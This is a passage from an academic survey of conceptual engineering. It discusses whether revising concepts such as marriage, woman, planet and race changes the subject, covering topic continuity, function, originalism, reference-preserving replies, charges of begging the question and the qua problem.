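However, a person can intend to change a concept without using it in this way. When astronomers redefined "planet", they were talking about the word. If concepts are words in an inner language, a person can presumably think about a concept in the same way, perhaps as the one she expresses by "woman", and set out to apply it differently. Whether she could succeed depends on what connects a concept to the things it refers to, and Antony says that every theory of this connection she knows of has problems. Antony has good reason to doubt that a decision could change the connection overnight, but less reason to rule out a change over decades of different practice.

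Antony keeps much of the reference-preserving reply but rejects conceptual engineering. She thinks there is a fact, though one very hard to discover, about whether WOMAN picks out females or people in a certain social role. If it picks out females, then the thought that trans women are women is false, and nobody can make it true by revising the concept. She finds this conclusion hard to accept. But many people strongly intuit that trans women are women, and she counts this as evidence that the concept picks out a social role. In that case, people who deny that trans women are women are mistaken in the same way as eighteenth-century people who thought that whales were fish. Her remedy is to persuade them and, in the meantime, to write fairer definitions into the law.

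Antony's view is close to Sawyer's view that the concept stays the same while people correct their beliefs. Sawyer counts the correction as conceptual engineering and Antony does not, but this difference is mostly about terminology.

### Accepting that the subject changes

Antony's advice to keep our old concepts is good only if those concepts pick out what we most need to think about. Kocurek lists Jennifer Nado and Steffen Koch among the philosophers who argue that changing the topic can be good because it can help people achieve their goals.

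Kate Manne's account of misogyny in *Down Girl* (2018) is a plausible example of an acceptable change of subject. People commonly use "misogyny" for a hatred of women that some individuals, mostly men, feel. Manne proposes to use it for the hostility that women face in a society and that serves to keep them in their place under a patriarchal order. This hostility is a feature of a social environment rather than a trait of individuals, and it could exist even if few men hated women. It is hard to believe that the two uses describe the same thing. But if the hostility matters more than the feelings behind it, the change of subject is no reason to reject Manne's concept. Koch goes further and holds that the notion of a topic explains nothing in conceptual engineering.

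Nado accepts that a new concept brings a new subject, but wants the new concept to serve some of the old concept's functions. She lets an engineer reject some of those functions, split them up or combine them with others.

The obvious objection is that people who asked about the old subject still don't have an answer. A man accused of misogyny may protest that he has never hated women. This may be a good defence against the old charge, but it is irrelevant if his accuser is using Manne's concept. If she also expects her audience to think of him as a hater of women, she is relying on both senses. She can avoid this by saying which concept she is using, and people can still use the old concept to ask the old question.

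Openness about replacing a concept prevents confusion, but it doesn't show that earlier speakers were wrong. Someone who thinks we have replaced the concept of rape can call the old one unjust, but she cannot say that a judge who applied it was wrong about rape. A reference-preserving reply, if it works, lets her say so. This may add little for someone drafting a statute, but it is most of what people want when they ask what rape or knowledge is.

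Pinder (2021), in *Conceptual Engineering, Metasemantic Externalism and Speaker-Meaning*, defends a smaller-scale change, using Paul Grice's distinction between what an expression means in a language and what a speaker means by it on some occasion. Pinder holds that externalism mainly concerns meaning in a language, while conceptual engineers mostly work on speaker-meaning. A philosopher who stipulates a definition of "woman" does not change English, but her readers can understand her use of the word throughout a book. Cappelen has argued that externalism makes conceptual engineering practically impossible, but on Pinder's account it is often easy.

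Pinder gives a normative answer to the change-of-subject objection. He asks whether speaking in the new way is justified, and Kocurek reads him as treating a change of topic as perhaps only one consideration among many. This answer may seem too easy, because Jackson's philosopher also used "free" in a new way and still didn't solve the problem of free will. On Pinder's view, the trouble is that this philosopher gave his audience no reason to care about his sense of "free", whereas Haslanger and Manne give reasons to care about their definitions. That seems right, but it also means that reformers must show why a new definition matters without relying on the importance of the old question. Getting readers to accept a definition temporarily is also not enough for a reformer who wants a whole country to think differently about marriage.

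### Topics that survive a change of meaning

Cappelen grants that engineering a word changes its intension, but denies that this always changes the topic. He thinks topics are coarser than intensions, so one topic can persist through several intensions. His evidence comes from how we report what other people say. Belleri, in *'You're changing the subject'*, illustrates this with two people who say that Charles is old, one meaning old for a golf player and the other old for a king. A third person can truly report that they both said Charles is old. Similarly, we can report what people in 1900 said about marriage, even if the word's intension has changed since. But another reporter might stress that the two speakers said different things about Charles, and Belleri uses this instability in our reports as part of a case against all such attempts to establish continuity.

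Sundell thinks Cappelen's view answers a critic who appeals to everyday judgements about whether people are on the same topic, but not one who begins from semantic theory. Suppose "family" once applied only to married couples with their children, and its intension has since widened. A speaker before the change says that every family includes a married couple, and a speaker after it says that some families do not. A theorist who knows both intensions can see that both sentences are true, so she has a reason to deny that the speakers really disagree. Repeating that they were both talking about families does not help, because she wants to know what makes that true.

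Cappelen, in *Conceptual Engineering, Topics, Metasemantics, and Lack of Control*, replies that Sundell is looking for an ingredient that stays the same throughout the change, and that there rarely is one. He quotes Timothy Williamson's observation that the history of a tree, a society or a word is united mainly by causal connections between its stages, and he thinks topics have a similar kind of history. On his view, whether two conversations share a topic also depends partly on what the participants think about that question and on the interests of whoever is interpreting them. He offers no necessary and sufficient conditions. He also separates what speakers say from the semantic values of their sentences, and holds that the two speakers disagree in what they say about families. Other people care enough about such disagreements to go to war over them, so a philosopher who attends only to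 semantic values has an unusual interest, which gives her no special authority.

Huetter Almerigi (2024), in *Do you value topic continuity*, welcomes this flexibility, since people do cooperate even when they mean different things by the same word. But it gives Cappelen little to say when an engineer and a critic disagree about whether the topic has changed. A causal history cannot settle this alone, because "meat" has an unbroken history from food in general to animal flesh. The other factors depend on participants and interpreters, who are the people disagreeing. McPherson, making a related point in correspondence with Cappelen, was tempted to accept the theory as an account of the ordinary phrase "same topic" and to conclude that theorists need a more interesting notion. The remark about war doesn't help either, since two countries can fight over a province while agreeing on all the facts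 about it.

The reference-preserving reply addresses Sundell's challenge directly. On this view, the two speakers were talking about the same thing, so at least one of them said something false. Sawyer (2019) makes a related criticism of Cappelen, whose theory does not use concepts. She argues that concepts are needed to explain how a topic can continue.

### The work a concept does

According to Cappelen, Sundell's own proposal is that function is what continues. Michael Prinzing holds that concepts are tools for thinking and that a concept's function makes it the concept it is. If the function of WATER is to keep track of a certain kind of substance, any concept with that function is WATER, however much people revise its content. Amie Thomasson compares concepts to artefacts, which have proper functions that explain why people kept making them.

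This view suits concepts that do a worthwhile job badly. It is less helpful with contested concepts, as Prinzing's own discussion of marriage shows. People use the concept of marriage to keep track of a legal arrangement, to uphold a religious sacrament and to pick out a special kind of romantic relationship. Prinzing thinks that when such functions conflict and nobody can reconcile them, people are probably using more than one concept. The two sides in the dispute over same-sex marriage may then have had different concepts all along, even though this is one of the disputes where people most want to say that both sides were discussing the same subject.

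*How Not to Not Change the Subject* argues that Haslanger's version has trouble with marriage for another reason. Suppose the function of MARRIAGE was always to capture a certain kind of relationship between two people. Same-sex couples could have that relationship before 2015, when the Supreme Court opened marriage to them throughout the United States, so it seems the concept must already have covered them. If it did not, its function must have been different, and the change in 2015 gave Americans a new concept. The paper's solution, which draws on Thomasson, is that the concept's proper function was to capture the relationship, and excluding same-sex couples was an accidental function that the concept could lose without ceasing to exist.

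The argument assumes that a concept's function determines exactly what it covers. A defender of Haslanger can deny this, because tools often work imperfectly. A smoke alarm is meant to detect fires, but a badly made one misses some. Similarly, a concept of marriage could have had the purpose of organising shared lives but failed to cover everyone who shared one. People can also dispute which of a concept's functions are proper and which are accidental. A conservative may say that marriage lasted because it bound fathers to the mothers of their children, and that restricting it to a man and a woman was therefore part of its proper function. Only a historical account of why people kept the concept could settle this dispute, and it might not favour the reformer.

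Cappelen objects that people may want to revise a concept's function too. The function of "family" could change a little, he says, while people went on talking about families. Thomasson's proper functions allow such small changes, but a functional view has more trouble with cases where the function stays the same and the subject changes. Chemists used both PHLOGISTON and OXYGEN to explain burning, and yet, as Mamin says, the move from one to the other changed the subject. A functionalist can describe the two functions more narrowly, one as tracking a substance that burning things give off and the other as tracking a gas that they combine with. But these functions differ in what the concepts are supposed to refer to, and the functional view was meant to avoid relying on reference.

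### Where a concept came from

In *Seven Puzzles of Thought and How to Solve Them* (2012), Mark Sainsbury and Michael Tye defend what they call originalism, the view that a concept's historical origin makes it the concept it is. MORNING STAR and EVENING STAR both refer to Venus, but people introduced them on different occasions, so they are two concepts. A single concept can also survive large changes in its content, as they think MEAT did when it narrowed to flesh.

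Originalism directly answers the premise that engineering a concept always replaces it. Anyone who says that a concept can survive small changes in content but not large ones faces a problem, because a long series of small changes can add up to a large one. Originalism also avoids this problem, because the size of the change doesn't matter on this view.

Some concepts are awkward cases because they seem to share an origin with another concept or to have two origins. Murray Gell-Mann and George Zweig independently introduced a concept for the particles we call quarks (Zweig called them aces). Sainsbury and Tye say that these two concepts fused into a third, whose origin was the fusion. Newton's concept of mass underwent the reverse process, fission, when it later gave rise to more specific concepts.

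A more serious problem is that this kind of continuity is too weak to answer the change-of-subject objection. If MEAT is one concept throughout, Mamin's two speakers who argue about whether apples are meat share every concept involved, yet they still have nothing to disagree about. The same could be true of marriage, since originalism allows that people in 1900 had our concept of marriage and were correct that two men could not marry.

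An originalist can reply that the view was never meant to do this, and that it leaves conceptual engineers free to choose between revising and replacing. Sainsbury and Tye describe mapmakers who study Marco Polo's confusing notebooks and conclude that "Madagascar" names an island. If the mapmakers are trying to follow Polo's usage, they keep his concept but unwittingly change what it refers to. If they give up on Polo and simply decide to name the island "Madagascar", they create a new concept. An engineer could likewise present her proposal as a revision or as a fresh start, depending on which would persuade more people. But if the choice is hers, she cannot use it to show the critic that she has answered his question. Sawyer can show him this if she is right that the concept has always referred to the same property.

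### What "topic continuity" should mean

McPherson and Plunkett (2021), in *Topic Continuity in Conceptual Engineering and Beyond*, apply conceptual engineering to the phrase at the centre of the dispute. They set aside the question of what topic continuity is, and ask what people assessing a proposed change of meaning should use the phrase to keep track of. They identify six things that might continue, more or less, after a word's meaning changes:

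- people can still use the word to communicate directly;
- their disputes remain substantive and do not become merely verbal;
- they can still report what earlier speakers said;
- the word represents much of what it did before;
- they can still talk about whatever mattered to earlier users;
- they can still draw the inferences that competent speakers used to draw.

The interests of the people in a conversation determine how much each of these factors counts and how much continuity is enough to preserve the topic. The same proposal can therefore preserve the topic in one conversation and change it in another.

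Their main example is Peter Railton's proposal that what is good for a person is, roughly, whatever she would want her actual self to want if she knew nearly everything and reasoned perfectly about how to achieve her ends. If this definition causes no misunderstandings but doesn't guide people's choices the way the word "good" used to, people trying to decide how to live may reasonably say that Railton has changed the topic, while people who mainly need the word to settle their differences may reasonably say that he has not. If the definition guided choices well but caused constant misunderstanding, each group may reasonably say the opposite.

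One might object that this gives too much influence to people with bad interests. Suppose a word tends to encourage racist inferences, and someone who values those inferences insists that losing them would change the topic. McPherson and Plunkett accept that such a person can affect what counts as continuity in her conversation. They reply that continuity is only one virtue in a proposal, and that there is a weighty objection to any proposal that preserves the word's tendency to encourage racist inferences. She therefore can't block a change just by appealing to topic continuity.

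This is a sensible guide to the drawbacks of changing a word, but it is a limited answer to the objection, because the objector and the engineer may care about different items on the list. For someone asking what knowledge is, continuity in what the word represents matters most, and the other items matter mainly as ways of securing it. A reference-preserving reply addresses only that item. Even if Haslanger is right about what "woman" has always referred to, her definition could still cause a great deal of misunderstanding.

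### Which question people are asking

Kocurek explains how people can replace a concept and stay on topic by distinguishing conceptual tools, which are whatever people think with, from conceptual roles, which are the jobs those tools do. For simplicity, he treats a tool as an intension and its role as being the meaning of a particular word. An engineer can then redefine a word by giving it a new intension, or relabel an intension by giving it a new word.

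Whether either of these changes the topic depends on what the topic was. Kocurek makes this precise with a model that David Lewis proposed in 1988. A topic divides possible worlds into groups, called cells, and two worlds share a cell if they agree on everything within the topic. If the topic is the weather, two worlds with the same weather share a cell even if aliens invade only one of them. A statement is on topic if it is true throughout one or more cells and false everywhere else.

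A simplified version of the astronomers' decision in 2006 needs only four worlds, which differ in how people define two expressions.

| World | Definition of "planet" | Definition of "classical planet" |
|---|---|---|
| A | Old | None |
| B | Old | The old definition of "planet" |
| C | New | None |
| D | New | The old definition of "planet" |

Suppose the astronomers are asking which definition "planet" should have. This topic puts A and B in one cell, and C and D in another. The proposal to adopt the new definition is true in C and D, which make up a whole cell, so it is on topic. The proposal to give "classical planet" the old definition is true in B and D, one from each cell, so it is off topic. If the astronomers had instead been asking whether to introduce "classical planet" in that sense, A and C would share one cell and B and D the other, and the verdicts would be reversed.

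Kocurek uses such cases against Nado and Prinzing. When astronomers want a new label for an old definition, they are looking for a new role for an existing tool, so a proposal has to change the role to be on topic. Preserving a concept's function is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for staying on topic. If the question is simply what to do about Pluto, a proposal to abandon the word "planet" may count as an answer. A proposal can also be terrible but still on topic, such as suggesting the inside of an active volcano when friends are deciding where to have dinner.

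The model also shows where the original objection still applies. Suppose someone asks whether Pluto meets the old definition of "planet", and the definition is clear enough to settle the question. The four worlds differ only in how people use words, so Pluto is the same in all of them. The answer is therefore the same too, and all four worlds belong to one cell for this question. The proposal to redefine "planet" is true in only two of them, so it is off topic, as the critic says.

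Kocurek acknowledges this difficulty and distinguishes two ways of asking what a planet is. A child filling in a worksheet wants information about planets as people currently use the word. An astrophysicist who asks the same question at a conference about Pluto already has that information and is inviting her colleagues to decide how to use the word. Kocurek thinks that philosophers regularly ask such questions in the second way. On that reading, someone who proposes to define knowledge as justified true belief is on topic, and the proposal fails because it gives the wrong verdict on the stopped-clock case. He adds that conceptual engineers may want to discourage the first kind of question anyway, for instance because the ordinary concept is too vague for a stable answer.

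The trouble with Kocurek's solution is that many people who ask what knowledge is, or whether two men could always have married, think they are asking about knowledge or marriage, not about a word. If the ordinary concepts are as vague as Kocurek suggests, some of these people may be asking questions that have no answer. If the concepts are not that vague, a decision about the word will not answer their questions. A reference-preserving reply offers them a revised definition as an answer to the question they asked, which is its clearest advantage over Kocurek's solution.

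### Solving the old problem

Even that advantage may not satisfy Strawson. According to *The Old Problem Problem* (2026), his objection still has no fully satisfactory treatment after more than sixty years, and a deeper objection lies behind it. Conceptual engineers might stay on the subject and still not solve the original problem. The paper tries to answer this deeper objection first, then uses that answer to develop a new reply to Strawson and to the charge that engineers answer questions nobody was asking. It recommends a more pluralist picture of conceptual engineering.

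The deeper objection applies to reference-preserving replies as much as to their rivals. Suppose "warm" and "cold" had always referred to ranges of temperature. A physicist with a thermometer could then tell Jessica and Luke which of them was wrong about the plate, but she would still have to explain why it had seemed so reasonable to say that neither was wrong.

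## Whether the reference-preserving reply begs the question

Defenders of a reference-preserving reply claim that an answer using the revised concept still answers the question people asked. That is true only if people's word already referred to what the revised concept picks out, which is exactly what anyone who raises the change-of-subject objection doubts. A defender who simply asserts that it did seems to be assuming what she has to prove.

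### The disputed premise

Let K be some kind of thing, such as a union that any two adults can enter. The reply then runs as follows:

1. Before the revision, people's word referred to K. (This is the disputed premise.)
2. The revised concept refers to K.
3. If the word and the concept refer to the same thing, a true account of that thing in terms of the concept answers a question that people ask about it with the word.
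4. So a true account in terms of the revised concept answers the question people were asking.

An argument begs the question if it relies on a premise that nobody would accept without already accepting the conclusion. If the defender's only reason for premise 1 is that the revision would otherwise change the subject, she has given the critic no independent reason to accept the premise. This charge is a reconstruction, since the published objections are narrower, but defenders can argue in a circle in several ways.

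The easiest way to argue that a word has kept its reference starts from a sentence that looks trivial. People in 1900 used the word "marriage" to talk about marriage. Marriage is a union that any two adults can enter. So people in 1900 were talking about a union that any two adults can enter. The same reasoning would show that people who once called bread "meat" were talking about animal flesh, which they weren't. The first premise is trivial only if "marriage" refers now to what it referred to in 1900, so using it to show that the reference hasn't changed begs the question.

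The nearest published version of the charge is Díaz-León's objection that Haslanger needs speakers' judgements to choose the paradigm cases and the type they share. Suppose a theorist counts step-parents among the paradigm parents because she already thinks that parents are caregivers. Her paradigms will then have caregiving in common only because she chose them that way. Díaz-León does not call this circular. She says that people can use "parent" and "marriage" more or less inclusively, and that there are very good practical and political reasons to use them inclusively. But those reasons bear on which concept people ought to use and don't show which one they have been applying.

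Sawyer's argument may also be circular. She holds that a change of meaning counts as amelioration, rather than drift, only if the topic stays the same. Her evidence that it does stay the same in debates about marriage and rape is largely that "we want to say" both sides share a topic, but a critic may not want to say this. She suggests that continuity of topic entitles us to call a theory of marriage correct or incorrect. She also holds that a topic can survive a change of meaning only if the whole community could be wrong about it. These claims give no independent support to someone who doubts both that the topic survived and that a community can be wrong about marriage. Sawyer's appeal to moral truths does give independent support, but that support is stronger in the case of rape than in the case of marriage.

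### Defending a revision and claiming a discovery

The reply doesn't beg the question if it is used only to rebut a general claim. Suppose the critic argues that revising a definition must always change the subject, because the word then applies to different things. One counterexample refutes this. Scientists once defined atoms as indivisible and later found that atoms have parts. If the critic agrees that they found out something about atoms, he has to admit that a revision can preserve reference. The defender then only has to point out that the critic hasn't ruled out the same for "marriage", not show that it is so.

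The critic could insist that the physicists changed the subject too. But then people change the subject whenever they learn enough to rewrite a definition, and it is hard to see why anyone should avoid changing the subject in that sense.

Díaz-León sets out a good example of this defensive use from Haslanger's work on race. Error theorists about race hold that "race" refers to nothing. They can argue that ordinary speakers understand races to be natural divisions of humanity, so either such divisions exist or there are no races. On that argument, the meaning of the word rules out a social account, so nobody needs to examine the evidence for one. Haslanger gives the externalist answer that speakers can be wrong about the nature of what they are talking about. This answer succeeds as a defence because it shows that the error theorist needs another premise, but it does not show that "race" refers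 to a social kind.

Haslanger makes a positive claim when she says that her analysis of "parent" reveals an existing meaning, so she needs evidence for it. Showing that reference might have stayed the same doesn't show that it did. The charge of circularity therefore applies to the positive use of the reply, unless the defender has independent grounds for premise 1.

She also needs the positive claim to reach the conclusions that matter most to her, such as that the judge who applied the marital exemption was wrong about rape. With the defence alone, she can say only that he may have been wrong.

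### A hundred past applications

Records of how people used a word might seem to be the independent grounds she needs. Suppose a historian collects 100 occasions on which people applied some word. The old definition fits 97 of the things they applied it to, and the revised kind includes 88 of them. If each thing fits at least one of the two accounts, the figures break down like this:

| | In the revised kind | Not in the revised kind |
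|---|---|---|
| Fits the old definition | 85 | 12 |
| Does not fit the old definition | 3 | 0 |

The critic says the word referred to whatever fits the definition. On his reading, people made three mistakes, and the revised concept wrongly leaves out twelve things the word covered. The externalist says the word referred to the revised kind, so people made twelve mistakes because they had a poor definition. Both readings are consistent with all 100 records.

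The critic may prefer his reading because it attributes fewer mistakes to people, but exactly these figures can call for opposite verdicts on two different words. Suppose the word is "gold", and prospectors define it as the shiny yellow stuff in stream beds. Eighty-five of their finds were shiny yellow gold, twelve were pyrite, and three were gold under a dark coating, which someone recognised as gold by its weight. Most philosophers would say that the pyrite was never gold, even though it fit the prospectors' definition.

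Now suppose the word is "weed", which gardeners define as a plant growing where the gardener doesn't want it. A botanist proposes to redefine it as a plant of a species that spreads aggressively. Of the hundred plants that people called weeds, 85 were unwanted and belonged to such species. Twelve were unwanted plants of other species, such as a sunflower that had seeded itself among the lettuces. The other three were clumps of mint, which spreads aggressively. The owner had planted them on purpose, but visitors called them weeds. Hardly anyone would say that the gardeners were wrong to call the sunflower a weed. The counts are the same for both words, so something else must explain the difference.

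There is also a general reason why the count is such weak evidence. People who believe a definition will mostly apply the word to things that fit it, whether or not the definition is right. A score of 97 is therefore about equally likely whether the word refers to whatever fits the definition or refers to the revised kind and people have a mistaken definition, so the score gives us little reason to favour either hypothesis. This is especially true of "marriage", because churches and courts enforced the old definition.

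Some of Sawyer's examples are easier for the externalist than this one. She says that if "Latino" meant a person of a certain biological race, it applied to nobody, because there are no biological races. As with "atom", the word's past applications favour the revised account over the old definition. But an error theorist can still say that the word referred to nothing.

Mallon (2006), in *‘Race’: Normative, Not Metaphysical or Semantic*, finds this kind of deadlock throughout the philosophy of race. Sceptics say there are no races. Constructionists say races are social groups, and some naturalists say they are, or once were, partly isolated breeding populations. Yet all three camps can accept the same facts, for example that there are no racial essences, that people classify one another by features such as skin colour and ancestry, and that this classification has had oppressive effects and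 influences whom people marry. According to Mallon, the camps disagree about whether races exist mainly because they combine these facts with different theories of what "race" refers to.

Mismatches between a kind and past usage do not settle whether a word refers to that kind. The sceptic K. Anthony Appiah argues that "race" cannot refer to breeding populations, because those populations have different members from the groups people call races and explain different things. The naturalists Philip Kitcher and Robin Andreasen know about these mismatches and accept them. Mallon concludes that philosophers should stop relying on a theory of reference to decide how to use "race" and weigh practical and moral considerations instead. This is good advice for choosing the categories on a census form, but it is less useful for working out whether people in the past were wrong about race.

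### Strict and loose subject matter

Belleri thinks the dispute about changing the subject has a more basic fault, because neither side has said how to identify a subject. In *'You're changing the subject'* she argues that replies that appeal to topics, functions and reference all fail in the same way. In each case, the defender names something that a revision preserves, but the critic can point to something else that it changes.

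Cappelen's topics depend on reports that two speakers said the same thing. *Downplaying the change of subject objection to conceptual engineering* (Belleri, 2021) shows how unstable such reports are by comparing two definitions of torture. A United Nations convention covers severe physical or mental suffering inflicted to obtain information or to punish. A 2002 United States Justice Department memorandum required pain at the level of death, organ failure or the permanent impairment of a significant body function. Suppose a prisoner's organs failed under interrogation. Officials using either definition would report that he was tortured, and a journalist could write that they said the same thing. She could also write that they said different things, because they would have contradicted each other if his injuries had been less severe.

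Functions raise a similar problem. An engineer can say that the concept of marriage has always served to pick out unions in which two adults take on duties of care. A critic can say that until the late twentieth century it served to pick out such unions within a patriarchal system that recognised only heterosexual couples, and no longer does. Belleri thinks both descriptions are legitimate. The narrower one also explains more about how the concept arose and spread, so the engineer cannot dismiss it as irrelevant.

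In arguing against Sawyer, Belleri grants that people in the 1950s and people in 2022 used the word "marriage" to refer to the same social kind. But people in the 1950s thought of marriage as promoting the values of a patriarchal society, and many people no longer do. The critic can ask why this difference isn't a difference in subject. This would challenge premise 3, because the critic would be asking whether sameness of reference is enough for sameness of subject.

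Belleri explains all three failures by distinguishing strict from loose subject matter. Suppose Mia says "The leaves are green" and has olive-green in mind. Strictly, she is talking about the leaves being olive-green, and loosely, about their being green in some way or other. Someone testing her colour vision needs the strict description, while someone who wants more greenery on a balcony needs only the loose one. Neither description gives the only correct subject of her remark. Likewise, a conservative named Paul and a progressive named Saul both say that John and Mary are married. Loosely, they are talking about the same thing, but strictly, Belleri says, Paul is talking about a union that only a man and a woman can enter, and Saul about one that same-sex couples can enter too.

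She calls the resulting debate a "defective dialectic". The critic never said at the start which sense of "subject" he meant, so whenever the engineer finds a loose subject that has stayed the same, he can demand a stricter one. The engineer exploits the same vagueness when she picks a loose sense that gives her the answer she wants. Each side can accuse the other of unfairness, and neither can make progress.

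To repair this, Belleri asks the critic to say first which sense he has in mind. If he says that conceptual engineering changes the strict subject matter, the engineer can agree but argue that the loose subject matter stayed the same. They can then discuss which of the two matters. The critic might say that changes in strict subject matter explain why people talk past each other. The engineer might answer that changes in meaning already explain this, without any notion of subject matter. They may never agree, since they may care about different things, but each will know what the other is claiming.

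Belleri concludes that engineers may dismiss the objection in its present vague forms, but she still draws some practical lessons from it. New concepts can cause misunderstandings, merely verbal disputes and interrupted inquiries, whether or not they change the subject. Engineers should prepare for this by helping people notice when they are using a word differently. Once people notice, they may find the change of subject harmless or even welcome.

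Her argument works better against appeals to topics and functions than against appeals to reference. If thinking of marriage differently is enough to change the subject, then so is learning that water is H₂O. The critic can use "subject" that strictly, and his accusation is then true, but it is harmless, because chemists changed the subject in that sense and still told people what water is. The reply would also succeed as a defense if the argument ended in a draw, since the critic was the one who claimed to have found a fault.

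The Paul and Saul example also presupposes an answer to the question that divides the externalist from the critic. Belleri assumes that Paul's word is strictly about unions of a man and a woman, and when she makes the notion of a strict subject more precise, she identifies Paul's by consulting conservative legal texts. Sawyer would deny that a legal text can settle what Paul is thinking about.

Loose subject matter, however, doesn't help an engineer who makes the positive claim. Paul and Saul might both be talking, loosely, about unions that carry certain rights and duties, and both be saying something true. To show that Paul is wrong about who can marry, the engineer needs a subject precise enough to make his statement false.

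### Inquiries that let words change

Belleri's earlier paper distinguishes two kinds of inquiry instead of trying to show that the subject stays the same. In a semantically conservative inquiry, the key words have to keep their meanings. A child who asks whether fish lay eggs wants to know about the animals people now call fish, and a biologist counting the fish in a lake must not redefine "fish" halfway through. In a semantically progressive inquiry, participants are prepared to change a word's meaning to give a better answer, as astronomers did with "planet".

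Belleri thinks the aim of answering the initial question holds a progressive inquiry together. She imagines a philosopher, Erika, who asks whether free will is compatible with determinism at a time when "free will" means the capacity to do otherwise. Erika comes to think that the term fits people's intuitions about cases better if it means being the sole source of one's actions, and she concludes that free will and determinism are compatible. Belleri accepts that Erika has changed the subject, but says that her inquiry continued, because she was still trying to answer the question she began with.

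Belleri advises philosophers to be open about this. A philosopher can ask whether marriage is necessarily between a man and a woman, add that the meaning of "marriage" is open to revision, and mention any revisions in her answer. Belleri recognises that some changes go too far. Someone who revises "fish" while asking whether whales are fish may do better to drop the question and ask whether whales breathe through gills.

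But trying to answer a question is different from answering it. Jackson's philosopher made free will compatible with determinism by defining "free" to suit himself. Even if he had announced at the start that the word was open to revision, his audience still wouldn't know whether determinism leaves them free in the sense they were asking about. Belleri replies that conceptual engineers usually have good grounds for suspecting the concepts they examine, and that a critic would have to argue that there is no reason to revise them. This asks too much of the critic, because people can have good reason to want the old question answered first even when the concept needs revision.

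Externalists may object that inquirers cannot change a word's meaning just by being willing to. Belleri borrows Pinder's answer that they can still change what they themselves mean by it, so her approach does not depend on externalism being false. It does not need premise 1 either, but without that premise it gives Erika no grounds for saying that people who disagreed with her in 1994 were mistaken about free will.

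### What the critic assumes

Externalists can accuse the critic of begging the question too. Haslanger complained in 2005 that philosophers usually treat the intuitions of native speakers as the final authority on what "race" and "gender" mean. A critic does something similar if he infers a change of reference from the fact that most people would have rejected the revised definition. He assumes that current use, or the description people have in mind, fixes what a word refers to. Externalists deny this, and Ball's argument against the view that meaning is current use gives another reason to question it.

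Dembroff (2021) raises the charge of begging the question against an argument that the category of women is the biological category of adult human females. The argument uses claims about language to conclude that "woman" has a single philosophically relevant meaning, which refers to a biological category, and then treats this meaning as a reliable guide to what women are. Dembroff finds the support for its key premises confused at best, and more often "question-begging or false". Someone who relied on this argument to show that Haslanger had changed the subject would be assuming as much as Haslanger does.

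This countercharge applies only to some critics. A critic who says "You have changed the subject" is making a claim about what the old word referred to, and he owes evidence for it. But a critic may say only "You have not shown that you answered my question", and for that he needs neither a view about what the old word referred to nor a theory of reference. Pinder, who objects to Haslanger's use of externalism to justify the counterintuitive consequences of her revisions, made this second kind of demand when he asked externalists for good evidence of shared reference. Externalists do not meet it by pointing out that the critic's theory of reference is controversial.

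### Evidence that does not assume the conclusion

Such evidence may lie in how people like the prospectors and the gardeners react to new information. A prospector who learns that his nugget is pyrite will say that it was never gold, and if he paid for it, he will want his money back. A gardener who learns that sunflowers don't spread aggressively will still pull up the one among her lettuces and call it a weed. Anyone can observe these reactions without first deciding what "gold" and "weed" refer to.

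Both sides can also accept them as evidence, because the pyrite was never gold on either side's theory. An externalist will say that "gold" referred to the metal itself. Someone who thinks descriptions fix reference can say the prospectors had a further description in mind, such as "whatever passes the assayer's test".

One kind of evidence is whether people deferred to experts before anyone proposed the revision. Burge's patient relied on doctors to know what arthritis is, which is a reason to think his word never applied to the pain in his thigh. The deference should predate the dispute, because people who have taken sides may choose experts who agree with them. People may also disagree about deference itself. De Brabanter and Leclercq, in *From Semantic Deference to Semantic Externalism to Metasemantic Disagreement*, distinguish two kinds of disagreement. In one, speakers agree on the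 kind of deference a word calls for but not on what exactly determines its meaning. In the other, they disagree even on the kind of deference. Both could arise over marriage. A Catholic may defer to the Church and a lawyer to the statute, while a couple who exchanged vows on a beach may not think they need to defer to anyone.

Readiness to accept correction is further evidence, and the three exceptional cases in the table are more informative about it than the other 97, because in them people's definition of a word conflicts with how they have applied it. The prospectors keep calling the coated nuggets gold although they aren't yellow, so they give up their definition. The visitors keep theirs and stop calling the mint a weed once they learn that the owner planted it. A historian who wants to know what "marriage" referred to should likewise look for cases where someone's definition conflicted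 with their judgement, and find out which of the two they gave up.

The third kind of evidence is retraction. People who have accepted a revision may say "I was wrong" or "We used the word differently then". Ball relies on the fact that people who change their minds about same-sex marriage tend to say "I was wrong". This evidence is weaker than it looks, because someone who now uses "marriage" in the wide sense will hear the old sentence "Two men cannot marry" as false even if the word once had a narrower meaning. "Bread is meat" sounds false to a modern speaker in the same way, although "meat" once meant food in general. A retraction about marriage is better evidence if the person stands by it after someone has explained that the word might have changed its meaning, though she may still be saying what her friends expect to hear.

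For the words in dispute, this evidence is mixed. Hale's reliance on a wife's supposed consent suggests that he could have accepted correction about rape if he had changed his mind about consent. Marriage law has long allowed for mistakes about who is married. When a court declares a bigamous marriage void, it holds that the couple were never married, even if they and all their neighbours believed otherwise. These mistakes are judged by the law's standard, so they do not show that the law itself could be wrong. With "woman", the evidence may even favour the critic. When people in the past were unsure whether to call someone a woman, they probably deferred to doctors more often than to anyone who studied social hierarchies.

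## What fixes reference when more than one kind fits past use

If a prospector wants his money back for a lump of pyrite, his reaction shows that "gold" does not apply to everything shiny and yellow. It does not show which kind the word applies to, because a real nugget is a sample of gold, of metal and of solid matter. This causes no dispute about "gold", but people disagree about which of several kinds "marriage" and "woman" refer to, so a defender of a reference-preserving reply needs a theory of what selects one of them.

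### One animal, many kinds

Philosophers call this difficulty the qua problem, from the Latin for "as". It arises if people fix a word's reference by pointing at a sample and applying the word to everything with the same underlying nature. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny give the example of an echidna, a spiny animal that is also a monotreme (an egg-laying mammal), a mammal and a vertebrate. It shares an underlying nature with the other members of each group. The gesture is the same whether someone points at it as an echidna or as a mammal, so pointing alone doesn't settle which kind the word refers to.

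Pointing at more samples helps only a little. If a speaker also points at a platypus, the word can't mean echidna, but it can still mean monotreme, mammal or vertebrate. She can exclude the last two by saying that the word doesn't apply to kangaroos. But she can't separate two kinds by pointing if they coincide in every case she has met.

Devitt and Sterelny answer that when speakers apply the word to samples, the descriptions they associate with it pick out the relevant nature. Someone who thinks of the creature as belonging to a species of spiny animal is naming echidnas, not mammals. On this hybrid theory, samples and descriptions fix reference together.

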